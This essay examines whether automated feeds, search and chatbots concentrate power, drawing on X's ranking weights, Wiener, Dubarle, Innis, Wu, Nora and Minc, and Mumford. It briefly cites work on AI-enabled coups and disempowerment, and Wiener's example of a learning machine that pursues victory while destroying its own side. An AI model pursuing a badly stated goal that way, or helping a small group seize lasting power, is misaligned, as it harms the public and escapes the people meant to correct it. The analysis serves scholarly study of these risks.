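# How Automated Control of Communication Systems Can Concentrate Political and Economic Power

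## The claim and the evidence that can test it

A communication system is any arrangement that carries messages between people or chooses which ones they receive. Examples include the telegraph, the postal service, radio stations, search engines and chatbots. For a long time, people made the decisions in these systems. A clerk accepted or refused a telegram, and an editor chose the front page. Machines now make a large share of these decisions. Beginning with the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1948, writers have warned that whoever controls the machines will gain power over everyone who depends on the messages.

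In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. Concentration of power here means a lasting shift of political or economic influence to fewer people, which others cannot easily reverse. By this definition, a company that wins most of a market but loses it three years later has not concentrated power, because the shift did not last.

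### Carriage, selection and generation

A communication system can control whether a message travels (carriage), who sees it (selection), and what it says (generation). A mobile network carries a text message or fails to deliver it. A search engine selects when it lists one plumber at the top of the results and another on page four. A chatbot generates text when it answers a question about a rental contract.

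Legislators have needed similar distinctions. In the U.S. Code, Congress defines telecommunications as pure carriage, meaning sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online services, contains a matching test. In the Council of the European Union text, a "mere conduit" escapes liability for what it transmits only if it does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or alter the content. A firm therefore counts as a carrier only while it neither selects nor generates content. The Act separately defines a recommender system as an automated system that suggests information or sets its order and prominence. Generation has no comparable category of its own. The American category of "information service" includes generating information, but also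 storing, processing and retrieving it.

Many products do all three. An email service carries letters, sorts some of them into a spam folder and offers to draft the reply.

Outsiders notice some forms of control more easily than others. A sender can check whether a message arrived by asking the recipient. When a platform ranks a post lower, the post still exists, and its author may attribute the small audience to bad luck because reach varies a great deal anyway. Arvind Narayanan makes this point in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) and adds that users also suspect suppression where there was none. Control of generated text can also be hard to notice, because there may be no original to compare the text against and two users who ask the same thing can get different wording.

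Control of a communication system is automated when a machine uses rules or a learned model to determine what the system carries, selects or generates, without a person deciding each case. People still write the rules, or choose the model's goal and training data.

### Feedback, ranking systems and chatbots

Feedback means using the results of past action to correct the next action. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener gives the example of the Panama Canal locks, where control rooms send orders to the towing locomotives, sluices and gates, and instruments signal that the machinery has carried them out. Without those signals, a lock master might wrongly assume that a locomotive had stopped and run a battleship into the gates. Wiener also distinguishes feedback that only supplies numbers for adjusting a system from feedback that changes its whole method of working, which he is willing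 to call learning (passage reproduced on organism.earth).

A ranking system is software that orders search results or posts, which determines what a person is likely to see. On social media, it produces a feed, a stream of posts that differs from user to user. The order matters because few people reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out the steps. For each request the software gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple statistical model thins these out. A neural network then estimates, for every post that remains, the probability that this user will reply to it, repost it, like it and so on. *Recommended Selves* (2026) likens this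 kind of reasoning to an actuary's, since the estimate for one user rests on what similar users did with similar posts. Last, the software multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose (the probabilities are made up) that post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 5% of a repost and 20% of a like, while post B has 0.5%, 8% and 40%. Leaving other actions aside, A scores 0.42 and B about 0.35, so A appears first. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. If only that weight changes, and the posts and the forecasts of what the user will do stay the same, A falls to 0.25 and B to about 0.31, so B appears first. Li and Gao describe the forecasts as a prediction task and the weights as a judgment that the platform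 makes and can easily change.

Whatever the user does with the post goes back into the system as data. Platforms therefore rank by engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, even when their managers care about other things. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, engagement gives the software an immediate result for every post, whereas nobody can measure how one post affected a user's long-term contentment.

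A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to reply in ordinary language. Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. They then train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, some from people and some from other software. A company uses this later training to settle much of what the chatbot will help with and what it will decline. Lazar argues that the real target of this training is the person typing, who loses certain options as a result, although developers usually describe it as a way of governing the model. Chatbots also do a lot of selecting, since summarizing ten articles means leaving out most of what they say.

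### Four links

The claim that automated control concentrates power is really a chain of four claims:

1. Scale: automation lets a few people run a channel that reaches a very large public.
2. Few hands: control of the channel passes to a small number of owners or officials.
3. Influence: that control changes what people believe, do or buy.
4. Persistence: the controller keeps the gain despite rivals, courts and users who leave.

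The conclusion fails if any link fails, so it can be doubtful even when each link is likely. If each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has only about a 40% chance.

The argument for scale starts from the fact that powerful people have always needed helpers, and helpers can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through a society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about states, which have historically needed their populations and so were limited in how far they could pursue their own survival to the harm of everyone else. Both works are mainly about future AI that could replace people across whole institutions, but the claim about communication requires only that running a channel takes fewer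 willing people than it used to.

Scale alone does not concentrate control of a channel. Software that is cheap to run for millions of people can still have thousands of independent operators, as in the "fediverse", a group of social networks that run on separately owned servers and exchange posts. The second link holds only if something else concentrates users or ownership, such as high fixed costs, the advantage of joining a network that everyone else already uses, or a government order.

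Influence is a separate matter again, since people can see a message and ignore it. They can also believe it and do nothing.

People who make the claim give persistence the least attention, although the definition of concentration depends on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, for catastrophic risk, concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment; one must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Claims about smaller harms can fairly be held to the same standard. A platform owner who tilts a feed may lose influence if users move to a competitor, a court rules against the owner, or the winners of the next election are unfriendly.

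### An invented example

Suppose a feed has 10 million users who each see 50 posts a day, for a total of 500 million views. Someone at the company changes one setting, such as the weight given to posts about a tax proposal, and redirects 2% of those views, or 10 million a day, to different posts. For the average user, this changes one post in 50, which would be hard to notice. The company would need no extra staff to do this, even if the feed had 100 million users.

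A newspaper editor who wants a comparable shift needs reporters to write the stories and section editors to make room for them. Any of these people can argue, delay, resign or tell a rival paper. The editor may well win, but persuading them takes time. Everyone who buys the paper can also see the same front page and complain about it.

Lazar argues that a platform's leaders can change how it acts on billions of people without relying on anyone else's voluntary compliance. This slightly overstates their independence, because an engineer has to make the change and colleagues may see it. But few people have to agree to it. Platforms also change their ranking weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out, so a self-interested adjustment would be one among many ordinary ones.

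The example's figure of ten million views measures only scale and doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Even that figure is uncertain, because users pass posts on to one another. Narayanan illustrates this with a simplified simulation in which he lowers the chance that users see a given post. A 10% cut barely changes how far the post spreads, while a 20% cut reduces its reach tenfold. The particular numbers don't matter to his argument, which is that a small change to a setting can have a small or drastic effect, and that the person who makes it may not know in advance which to expect.

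### What each kind of evidence can test

Theory, meaning a mathematical model or a carefully stated argument, can show whether any of the four links follows from certain assumptions. It cannot show that the assumptions hold in a real market or country, or how big an effect is. Simulations count as theory here. Li and Gao rebuilt X's ranking software and fitted simulated users to posts from the 2024 American election, so that they could change one component and keep everything else the same. They note that neither outside audits nor field experiments on real users can do this. But their results depend on whether the simulated users behave like real ones.

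Historical cases are the best evidence on whether power ends up in few hands and stays there, because both take years to play out. A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible or disprove a universal rule, but it can't show how often the thing happens or what would have happened otherwise. Historical cases are also a biased sample, because historians write more about monopolies and coups than about channel owners who tried to gain power and failed.

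A natural experiment uses a chance circumstance in place of random assignment. If hills block a radio signal from some villages but not from otherwise similar neighbors, and the two groups later vote differently, the radio probably caused the difference. This is strong evidence on influence because it concerns the real behavior of whole communities. But if the villages behind the hills were also poorer, poverty could explain the difference instead. And where people rather than automated systems chose what to broadcast, as they did for most of the history of radio and television, the result doesn't show whether automation lets fewer people run the channel.

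In a controlled experiment, the researcher decides who sees what, for instance by giving an altered feed to randomly chosen users. This isolates influence more cleanly than any other method, and it does not always require the platform's permission. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes studies in which volunteers install a browser extension that moves posts up or down, or edits them, as the page loads; its own experiment used screenshots of Reddit, a discussion site, instead of a live feed. But such studies are usually short and change the feed for only a few people. When a platform changes the feed for all its users, politicians and publishers start writing different posts, and an experiment on a few thousand volunteers will miss that. Such an experiment also cannot show that any platform owner has made, or would make, the same changes to the feed.

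Observation is the most direct evidence of scale, of who holds a channel, and of what they do with it. It includes audits of what a system shows, leaked documents, published code and records of blocked websites. It is poor evidence of motive. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, reports a link between unwanted comments and a post's rank, and says that the pattern neither establishes nor rules out a deliberate design. Access to code is only a limited help. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann judged the code that X released in 2026 less transparent than it first appears. Earlier versions contained preferences that a reader could find in the code, whereas a trained model now controls the selection.

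Economic measurement covers market shares, prices, profits, and how often new firms enter and survive. It can directly test whether control is in a few hands and, if the data cover a long enough period, whether commercial power lasts. It is of little use for testing political influence. A high market share is also ambiguous, since customers may stay because they are trapped or because the product is good, and the share itself depends on how the analyst defines the market.

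Anyone assessing the whole chain therefore has to combine results from different methods, and often from different media and decades. Evidence on influence may come from radio and evidence on persistence from the telegraph. Combining them assumes that feeds and chatbots resemble those older channels in the respects that matter, which is open to dispute.

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener was more pessimistic about social science. He wrote that social scientists work with short runs of data and disturb what they study. An investigation of the stock market, for example, is likely to upset the stock market. He thought much of the subject would have to keep using the narrative methods of historians. Large experiments on live platforms, which were not available to him, address part of his objection, at least for influence, but they do little about the short runs of data. Facebook launched its News Feed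 in 2006 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the record of persistence covers at most about two decades for social media feeds and about four years for chatbots of that kind.

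## Norbert Wiener's warnings, 1948–1964

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed a system for aiming anti-aircraft guns by predicting where a dodging plane would be when the shell arrived, but the army chose a simpler design. After the atomic bombings of 1945, according to The New York Review of Books, Wiener decided to have nothing more to do with government or industry because he feared what secretive military and industrial organizations would do with computers.

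He then wrote for the public. *Cybernetics* (1948) takes its title from his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It mixes difficult mathematics with social criticism, and it sold far better than he or his publishers expected. In *La machine à gouverner* (2010), Triclot counts five reprintings in six months. Wiener warns in *Cybernetics* about who owns the media and about automatic machines, but he does so in different chapters and does little to connect the two warnings.

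### Why Wiener thought large societies unstable

Homeostasis is the ability of a body or a society to correct disturbances and stay stable. For example, an overheated person sweats and cools down. Wiener thought that modern societies had remarkably little homeostasis. But many Americans believed that selfish bargaining between buyers and sellers in a market leads to steady prices and the common good.

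Wiener's reply used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed. With two players, the theory often leads to a definite line of play. With three or more, players can gain by forming coalitions, but these are usually unstable. Suppose (the example is not Wiener's) that three people divide $100 by majority vote. A and B agree to take $50 each. C, who would get nothing, offers B $60 and keeps $40. Now A would get nothing, so A offers C an even split. Whatever the division, two of the three can always find another that pays them both more. Wiener saw this pattern of alliance and betrayal in business, politics, diplomacy and war, and concluded that the market has no homeostasis at all.

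Wiener went too far when he used game theory to argue that markets must swing between boom and failure. The theory shows that some games have no stable outcome, but not that this is true of a real market, with its contracts, courts and reputations. He pointed to business cycles, revolutions and wars, but each has other possible causes, and he measured none of them.

Wiener also admitted that perfectly clever and ruthless players are rare. He thought "knaves" more often exploit "fools", who are about as predictable as a rat in a maze. Radio ratings, straw polls and opinion surveys help sellers and political parties learn which statements will make people buy a brand of cigarettes or vote for a candidate. This is feedback, although in 1948 people still measured the response and changed the next message themselves.

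Wiener thought small communities regulated themselves better than large ones. He considered people fairly intelligent about matters they see for themselves and fairly generous about suffering in front of them. In a long-settled village, a man who keeps cheating his neighbors meets disapproval everywhere until he has to leave. In a large community, wealth protects the powerful from hunger, privacy and anonymity protect them from public opinion, and libel laws and ownership of the means of communication protect them from criticism. Wiener called control of the means of communication "the most effective and most important" of the forces that work against homeostasis.

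Wiener based this ranking on his view that a community extends only as far as information effectively travels, rather than on a one-by-one comparison of these forces. Neighbors can't disapprove of cheating they never hear about, so someone who controls the messages can prevent them from correcting it. But a stable community is not necessarily just, since villagers can drive out someone who complains about the mayor as well as someone who cheats.

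### The triple constriction

Wiener counted books, newspapers, radio, the telephone, the telegraph, the post, theater, films, schools and churches among the means of communication. Most of them also serve other purposes. A newspaper carries advertisements and earns money for its owner, and a college president has to seek funds from people who have money. Wiener thought that these secondary purposes were crowding out communication, partly because the means of communication were becoming more elaborate and expensive. A country paper could still send its own reporters around the villages for gossip, but it bought its national news and political opinions ready-made. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener argued more generally that information in America tends to become something to buy and sell.

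He called the result a triple constriction of the means of communication:

1. Profitable media push out less profitable ones.
2. The media that remain belong to a small class of wealthy people, and naturally express the opinions of that class.
3. The media attract people who want power, because they are one of the main routes to it.

The claim about ambitious owners partly conflicts with the claim about profit. Someone who wants influence may pay to keep a loss-making newspaper open, so the desire for power can preserve media that would otherwise have closed. Rich people would still own them, but more outlets might survive.

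Wiener counted information as belonging to a group only if it changes one member's behavior in a way that others notice and respond to. If a thousand people each suspect that a bridge is unsafe but can't tell one another, the town can't act on it. Because the communication channels of a large society serve money and power, he concluded that it has far less shared information than a small one, and that "the State is stupider than most of its components".

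This is doubtful as a general rule, since large societies can pay for courts, laboratories and statistical offices that no village could support. Wiener suggested measuring a group's independence by comparing the number of decisions that enter it from outside with the number made inside, but he didn't apply this measure to any actual town or country. His claim is more convincing about subjects where the people who own the channels would lose from open discussion.

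This argument depends on the cost and ownership of the media, not on automation. The people who decide what the public receives are editors, advertisers, publishers and bishops, and the argument would apply equally well to a town with a single hand-operated printing press. Wiener does discuss one proposal for selecting information by machine in the chapter, the engineer Vannevar Bush's mechanical aids for searching large libraries, but he expected little from it. He wrote that a machine could not find a book under an unfamiliar heading unless a person had already noticed that the heading fitted the book.

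The triple constriction therefore supports the "few hands" claim, one of the four in the chain, but doesn't show whether machines increase or reduce that concentration. They would weaken the argument from expense if they made publishing cheap, and strengthen it if only a few firms could afford them.

Wiener compared reformers to the mice who want to put a bell on the cat, and asked who could guarantee that ruthless power would not return to the people who want it most. This is a reasonable worry about any remedy, but he did not explain why earlier remedies had failed.

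### Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948, about two months after *Cybernetics* appeared, the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician. Triclot notes that a Manchester prototype, probably the first working computer in the modern sense, had run only that June. Dubarle described machines that could read to the blind, search the world's libraries, predict the path of an aircraft, run a postal bank or play chess. He then asked whether a state could have a *machine à gouverner*, a "governing machine" that would predict and steer a population. Wiener translated this part of the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

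Such a machine would collect information, for instance about production and markets, and combine it with the average psychology of the public to find the most probable course of events. In Wiener's translation, it would also take account of the quantities that can be measured. The French phrase, "mesures qu'il est possible de prendre", can also mean the steps that a government can take. Triclot reads it that way, so in his interpretation the machine would compare policies as well as forecast events. Nobody can predict human affairs exactly, so the machine would have to work with probabilities, as the anti-aircraft predictor did.

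With its help, the state would become the best-informed player in every field and the only one able to coordinate all the others. Dubarle thought the state could then offer everyone else a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan. Its advantage over the other players would let it do this without violence.

Dubarle did not expect this soon, because of the volume of information involved and because predictions about society are unstable. He wrote that the rules of human affairs, unlike those of chess, are incomplete and change over time, partly because people react to what has already happened. His example was the American presidential election of the previous month, in which the Gallup poll had forecast the wrong winner. The example is imperfect, since a poll can also fail because of a poor sample.

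Suppose that 10% of households would hoard flour if they heard no forecast, and that a public forecast raises this by half the figure it gives. If the government announces that 10% will hoard, 15% do, and the forecast is wrong. If it announces 20%, then 20% hoard, and the forecast is right. A forecaster can therefore allow for the public's reaction if it follows a known, fixed rule. Dubarle objected that the rule itself changes, sometimes very fast. By next year, households may distrust the government or have learned to hoard sugar instead.

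He saw only two conditions that could make such predictions stable:

- Most players are ignorant of what is going on, and a skilled player exploits them. This player may also organize a way of paralyzing the public's awareness.
- People are willing, for the sake of stability, to leave their decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges.

Wiener's English version of Dubarle's warning refers to "a skilled player". The French original, which the technology critics Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), has "joueurs avertis" ("informed players"), and its word for the public's condition is closer to "unawareness" than to "ignorance". The plural broadens the warning, since a ruling group could exploit an unaware public without a single ruler or central machine.

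Dubarle didn't say how anyone would keep a whole population unaware, but Wiener's chapter on the media suggests a method. People can react to a policy's results only if they find out about them. Whoever controls carriage in a communication system can stop the news, whoever controls selection can bury it under other stories, and whoever controls generation can produce stories that blame the shortage on foreign saboteurs. In the flour example, a government that keeps its forecast secret and also hides what happened last year removes most of the public's reaction and is left with the steadier 10%. This makes people easier to predict, even though the government understands them no better.

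Wiener's remark about villages implies a limit to this method. People judge well what they see for themselves, and a household can see that the shop has no flour. Control of the news works better for matters that few people can check, such as a distant war, the national accounts, or whether others are equally angry. The condition that people willingly defer to a few does not require deception, since they could defer out of trust, exhaustion or fear of disorder.

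Dubarle concluded that his century was poised between endless turbulence and an enormous political Leviathan, and he recommended that the inventors of cybernetics hire some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. He was soon calmer. In a September 1950 passage in the magazine *Esprit*, quoted by Triclot, he wrote that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

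### Wiener's reply, and his doubts about a science of society

Wiener answered in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the governing machine was not frightening in itself, because it could not take power on its own. The danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Leaders might also control people without the machines, through political techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had produced them. He believed that something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where planners were applying game theory to military and economic conflict and to propaganda.

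Wiener also counted bureaus, armies and corporations as machines if they use people as "cogs and levers and rods". This makes his warning broader but less specific to automation. A clerk used this way, unlike an automated system, can still refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

Wiener thought that real machines were still much too crude to dominate anyone, because they could not take account of the huge range of possibilities in human affairs. He thought they could rule only a society whose people had become so alike that the statistical differences between them had vanished. He described such a society as being in the last stages of increasing entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, because differences even out as entropy rises.

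This reassurance is weaker than Dubarle's. His machine used averages, and the average of a varied population can be steady even when its members are not. Machines can sometimes handle differences between people too, as the ranking software described earlier does by making a separate forecast for every user. Dubarle named a different obstacle, a public whose way of reacting keeps changing, which is harder to remove with more data or faster computers.

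Wiener also had doubts because he didn't believe in a precise science of society. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead had urged him to devote much of his energy to social problems, but he declined. He complained that social scientists have only short runs of data, and argued that adding more years doesn't help when conditions have changed. Statistics on steel from before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, describe two different industries. He compared this to a lens, which gives a sharper image when it is wider only if the glass is uniform throughout. He also complained that social scientists disturb what they study, since they live on the same scale as their subjects, while astronomers study objects too large for them to affect and physicists study particles so small that only the average matters.

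If Wiener was right about social science, a state with a governing machine would have the same short records as social scientists and would disturb its subjects even more. Yet he also believed that advertisers and parties were already using surveys to exploit the public. These views are compatible because an advertiser only needs this month's message to work a little better than last month's, while a scientist wants a law that will still hold in twenty years. The advertiser also wants to affect the people being studied, which would spoil a scientist's measurement. Influencing people through a communication system therefore requires much less knowledge than Dubarle's machine would, and the limits Wiener saw in social science would do little to prevent it.

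### Automatic factories and unemployment

Wiener's warning about machines was mainly about work. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, since no laborer can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He predicted that the next one would devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as some skilled carpenters had survived the first, but the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

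The 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* describes the factory Wiener had in mind. A central computer receives readings from thermometers, photoelectric cells and other instruments, and operates motors, valves and tools. The instruments then measure the results and send them back to the computer. The largest computers of the time cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Wiener estimated that a smaller model able to control a factory would cost only a few thousand if made in moderate numbers. The same machine could do the cost accounting and most clerical work, so it "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor". He exempted the corner grocery and the corner garage, and partly exempted farm work because the ground, the crops and the weather vary too much.

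Wiener expected the new tools to take ten to twenty years to come into wide use. A major war would shorten this to less than five, because the army would take the workers and the government would pay for the engineering, as it had with radar. Demand for purely repetitive factory labor would then end abruptly and for good. He predicted unemployment so severe that the depression of the 1930s "will seem a pleasant joke" by comparison.

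Wiener acknowledged that the timing was largely a matter of economics, in which he was no expert. His central argument was that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labor has to accept its conditions. This explains why wages would fall for a task that a machine can do, but not why displaced workers would fail to find other tasks. He based that claim mostly on the habits of industrialists, who he thought would take quick profits and leave the public to deal with the damage.

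Wiener connected unemployment to the concentration of power. At the end of the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he admitted that his field was contributing to "the concentration of power", and he believed that power always ends up with the most unscrupulous people. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh this contribution, but he called that "a very slight hope". He had also looked to the labor unions for a counterweight and had spoken to one or two senior people in the C.I.O., an American union federation. They listened with sympathy, but neither he nor they could take the matter further. He wrote that union officials knew all about wage disputes but were unprepared for larger political and technical questions.

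By 1954, Wiener wrote, he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as when the first edition came out. He had attended two large meetings with business managers and found many of them aware of the dangers.

That edition, from 1950, was darker and more political. In his introduction to a 1989 reprint, Steve Heims compares the two versions and quotes the 1950 edition's protest against organizations in which all orders come from above and none return. Such organizations lack feedback. The closing pages accuse the Catholic Church, the Communist Party and American anti-communism of crushing freedom of opinion between them, and describe the FBI as a political censor. Wiener urged his readers to resist, so that communication could have its proper scope as "the central phenomenon of society". He had attributed the threat to communication mostly to wealthy owners in *Cybernetics*, and now added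 governments and movements that demand loyalty.

Most of the criticism of America in those pages is missing from the 1954 text. Heims doesn't treat this as a change of mind. The campaign against suspected communists was at its height, so a publisher had good reason to want a milder book, and Wiener was busy with other projects. The new remark about business managers is better evidence of his mood than the missing pages.

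### Obedient machines and literal wishes

In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), his last book on the subject, Wiener called the unemployment "no longer conjectural". The book's new material is mostly about the motives of people who want machines.

Wiener described a type of engineer or organizer he called the gadget worshiper, whom he expected to find under both capitalism and communism. This person has no patience with human beings because they are undependable and unpredictable, and prefers meek subordinates. He likes machines even better because they are efficient and obedient, "never talking back", and never question his purposes, even when these are close to immoral.

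This is an early form of the argument about helpers who can refuse. Wiener was writing about subordinates in general and did not apply the argument to the media, but it fits them with little change. A publisher who replaces editors with software also loses the people who might have objected, a connection that was missing in 1948.

Wiener suspected another motive, the wish to pass responsibility for a terrible decision to something else, such as chance, a superior's orders, or a device that nobody fully understands but everybody supposes to be objective. He conceded that this motive was harder to prove in any particular case. He gave the example of a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks. A machine's supposed objectivity could also help meet Dubarle's condition of willing deference. People who would never hand their decisions to a politician might hand them to a machine they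 believed to be impartial, and so to whoever had set it up.

Machines had also begun to learn. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener described a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, much as a ranking system adds up its forecasts for a post. It then adjusted the weights according to which games it had won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel.

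Samuel's program had the simple goal of winning at checkers, but Wiener worried about goals that people state badly. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish on a magic charm for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine told to win a war game would pursue victory even if that destroyed its own side, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory. He did not think such machines would let people relax, and predicted "an ever more demanding struggle against the limitations of our intelligence" (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2019).

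Literal-mindedness in machines is a different danger from concentrated power, and the two do not always occur together. An owner gains power from a machine only if it does roughly what the owner wants. A machine that pursues a badly stated goal may harm the public without benefiting anyone.

Wiener's safeguard was that someone should be able to check the results along the way and turn back. He wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over. A passenger could reach that handle, but in a communication system usually only the operator, and not the people who receive the messages, can change the settings. The same safeguard would therefore protect the operator's purposes but not the public.

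## Later warnings and the opposite prediction, 1950–2024

Wiener gave dates for the automatic factory but not for the takeover of communication. Several later writers made claims about communication that are easier to check, because they proposed a mechanism and applied it to a particular medium, company or country. Some expected new media to concentrate power, while others expected them to take power away from the governments and firms that had it.

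### Monopolies that form and break up

Harold Innis was a Canadian political economist who had written histories of the fur trade, fishing, timber and paper. His lecture on communication, "Minerva's Owl", baffled and disappointed its audience, according to The New Atlantis' *The Tyranny of Now*. In *Empire and Communications* (1950), he argued that the material a society writes on influences how it governs itself. He thought durable materials such as stone, clay and parchment tend to favor decentralization, but he also associated them with hierarchical institutions. Papyrus and paper are light, so a capital can send orders to distant provinces and get reports back. Innis linked these media to large, centralized administrations, according to the P2P Foundation's *Empire and Communications* page.

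Innis extended the economic idea of monopoly to knowledge. According to media-studies.ca, important information in a society's communication network collects at certain points and travels outward from them. A group has a monopoly of knowledge if it controls those points and other people can't easily do without them. The medieval Church had such a monopoly through its Latin texts on parchment, until people who wrote in everyday languages on cheaper paper weakened it. A new medium can therefore break an old monopoly, but the people who control the new medium can then form another.

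In *The Bias of Communication* (1951) and later writing, Innis applied this to his own time. He believed that the mechanized press had created huge monopolies, largely immune from outside challenge. He also wrote that radio, which reached vast areas and did not require its listeners to read, favored centralization and bureaucracy. This claim is definite about direction but gives no date or size. The rule about light media is less definite. Paper helped kings run large states, but it also helped critics of the Church escape its control. Someone who knew only that a medium was light and cheap could not have predicted which would happen.

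In *The Master Switch* (2010), Columbia law professor Tim Wu described a similar pattern, which he called the Cycle, in American industries. Inventors and hobbyists develop a new medium, and at first almost anyone can use it. Then a single company or a cartel closes it. Eventually the closed industry falls to a newer technology or to government action. In a talk at Harvard Law School, Wu used AT&T as his main example. Its complete control of the telephone lines let it support new inventions and stop the ones it didn't want.

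Customers may help close a medium. The American Prospect (2011) compares Wu's book with the work of another law professor, Jonathan Zittrain, who argued that open computers and networks attract viruses and other mischief, and that this leads people to choose safer devices that one company controls, such as the iPhone.

The Cycle implies that closed systems open again, so it predicts lasting concentrations of power only if a few decades count as lasting. They may well count, since AT&T dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century, until the government broke it up in 1984. Wu did not say how long each stage should take, so an observer could explain an open internet as an early stage of the Cycle and a closed one as a later stage.

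### A French report on IBM and computer networks

In December 1976, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked Simon Nora, a senior finance official, to study how computers would change France. Nora and a colleague, Alain Minc, delivered their report in January 1978. It became a bestseller and appeared in English as *The Computerization of Society* (1980).

Nora and Minc thought that older computers had favored head offices for technical reasons, because the machines were huge, expensive and isolated. Small computers and networks removed this constraint, and an organization could now choose among several arrangements:

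- Deconcentrated: terminals in the branches do some of the work, but head office decides how much.
- Decentralized: independent users, such as notaries, run their own machines and connect to outside services when they want to.
- Autonomous: the user's machine is not connected to anything.

From now on, Nora and Minc wrote, "if there is centralization, it is a matter of will, not of constraint". In their examples, however, the will often belonged to people who profited from the existing arrangement. Large banks opposed electronic payment because it would reduce the advantage their many branches gave them over small banks. A computer network that published the current prices of perishable foods would have helped distant buyers and hurt middlemen, and nobody had put it into operation. Nora and Minc concluded that the pressure toward centralized networks was so strong that the government had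 to work against it by favoring small-scale computing.

Nora and Minc's most definite prediction was about IBM, which had 60 to 70% of the world computer market and had fought for permission from the American government to launch a satellite. They expected IBM to become a telecommunications operator soon and to build a network that it would control. The company had customers and a few rivals as a seller of machines, but they thought that controlling a network would make it take part, "whether it wanted to or not, in the government of the planet".

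This power would come from protocols, the rules that let machines exchange messages. If IBM used its own protocols, its customers could not easily switch to another firm's equipment or services. Nora and Minc wanted the telecommunications authorities to impose common protocols instead. The authorities had recently agreed on one, called X.25, despite pressure from the computer manufacturers. Nora and Minc admitted that standards might slow technical progress, and thought purely French rules would be worse than none, because French firms would lose their foreign connections. They also wanted European countries to build and launch their own satellites.

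Nora and Minc had a separate worry about data banks, most of which were American. France could use these, but the two argued that the way people organize and store information eventually shapes what others know, so depending on American data banks would be a form of "cultural alienation". This warning is about control over selecting information, whereas the IBM warning is mainly about control over transmitting it.

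Nora and Minc's prediction is unusually easy to check because they named a company. But they expected IBM to gain this position only if governments failed to act. They could also have been right about the power that comes from controlling a network but wrong about which firm would control it.

### Machines that obey

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), the American critic and historian Lewis Mumford argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technology is small in scale, and the craftsman or farmer who uses it directs it. Authoritarian technology began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organized thousands of people into armies, work gangs and bureaucracies. Mumford regarded these organizations as machines made of people. They were powerful, but a break in communication or a missing link in the chain of command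 could make them collapse.

Mumford thought automation had removed the most serious weakness of such systems, their dependence on human parts that were "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient". Wiener made much the same point about gadget worshipers that year. Mumford added that the modern system, unlike the ancient ones, won people's consent with a "magnificent bribe". It offered everyone food, transport, entertainment and instant communication in enormous quantities, provided they accepted everything it supplied and asked for nothing else.

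Mumford wrote that the remaining democratic technology would soon disappear unless people radically changed course. He set no year, and he insisted that this was a warning and "not a prediction". Such a warning is hard to refute, because if the disaster doesn't happen, the reason may be that people listened. The mechanism he described is easier to check, because if he was right, organizations that automate should need less cooperation from their staff.

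Mumford also believed that nobody was in charge of the new system, and that it had no visible ruler and had trapped even its managers and scientists. If he was right, the public has lost power but no small group has gained it, so power has not become concentrated.

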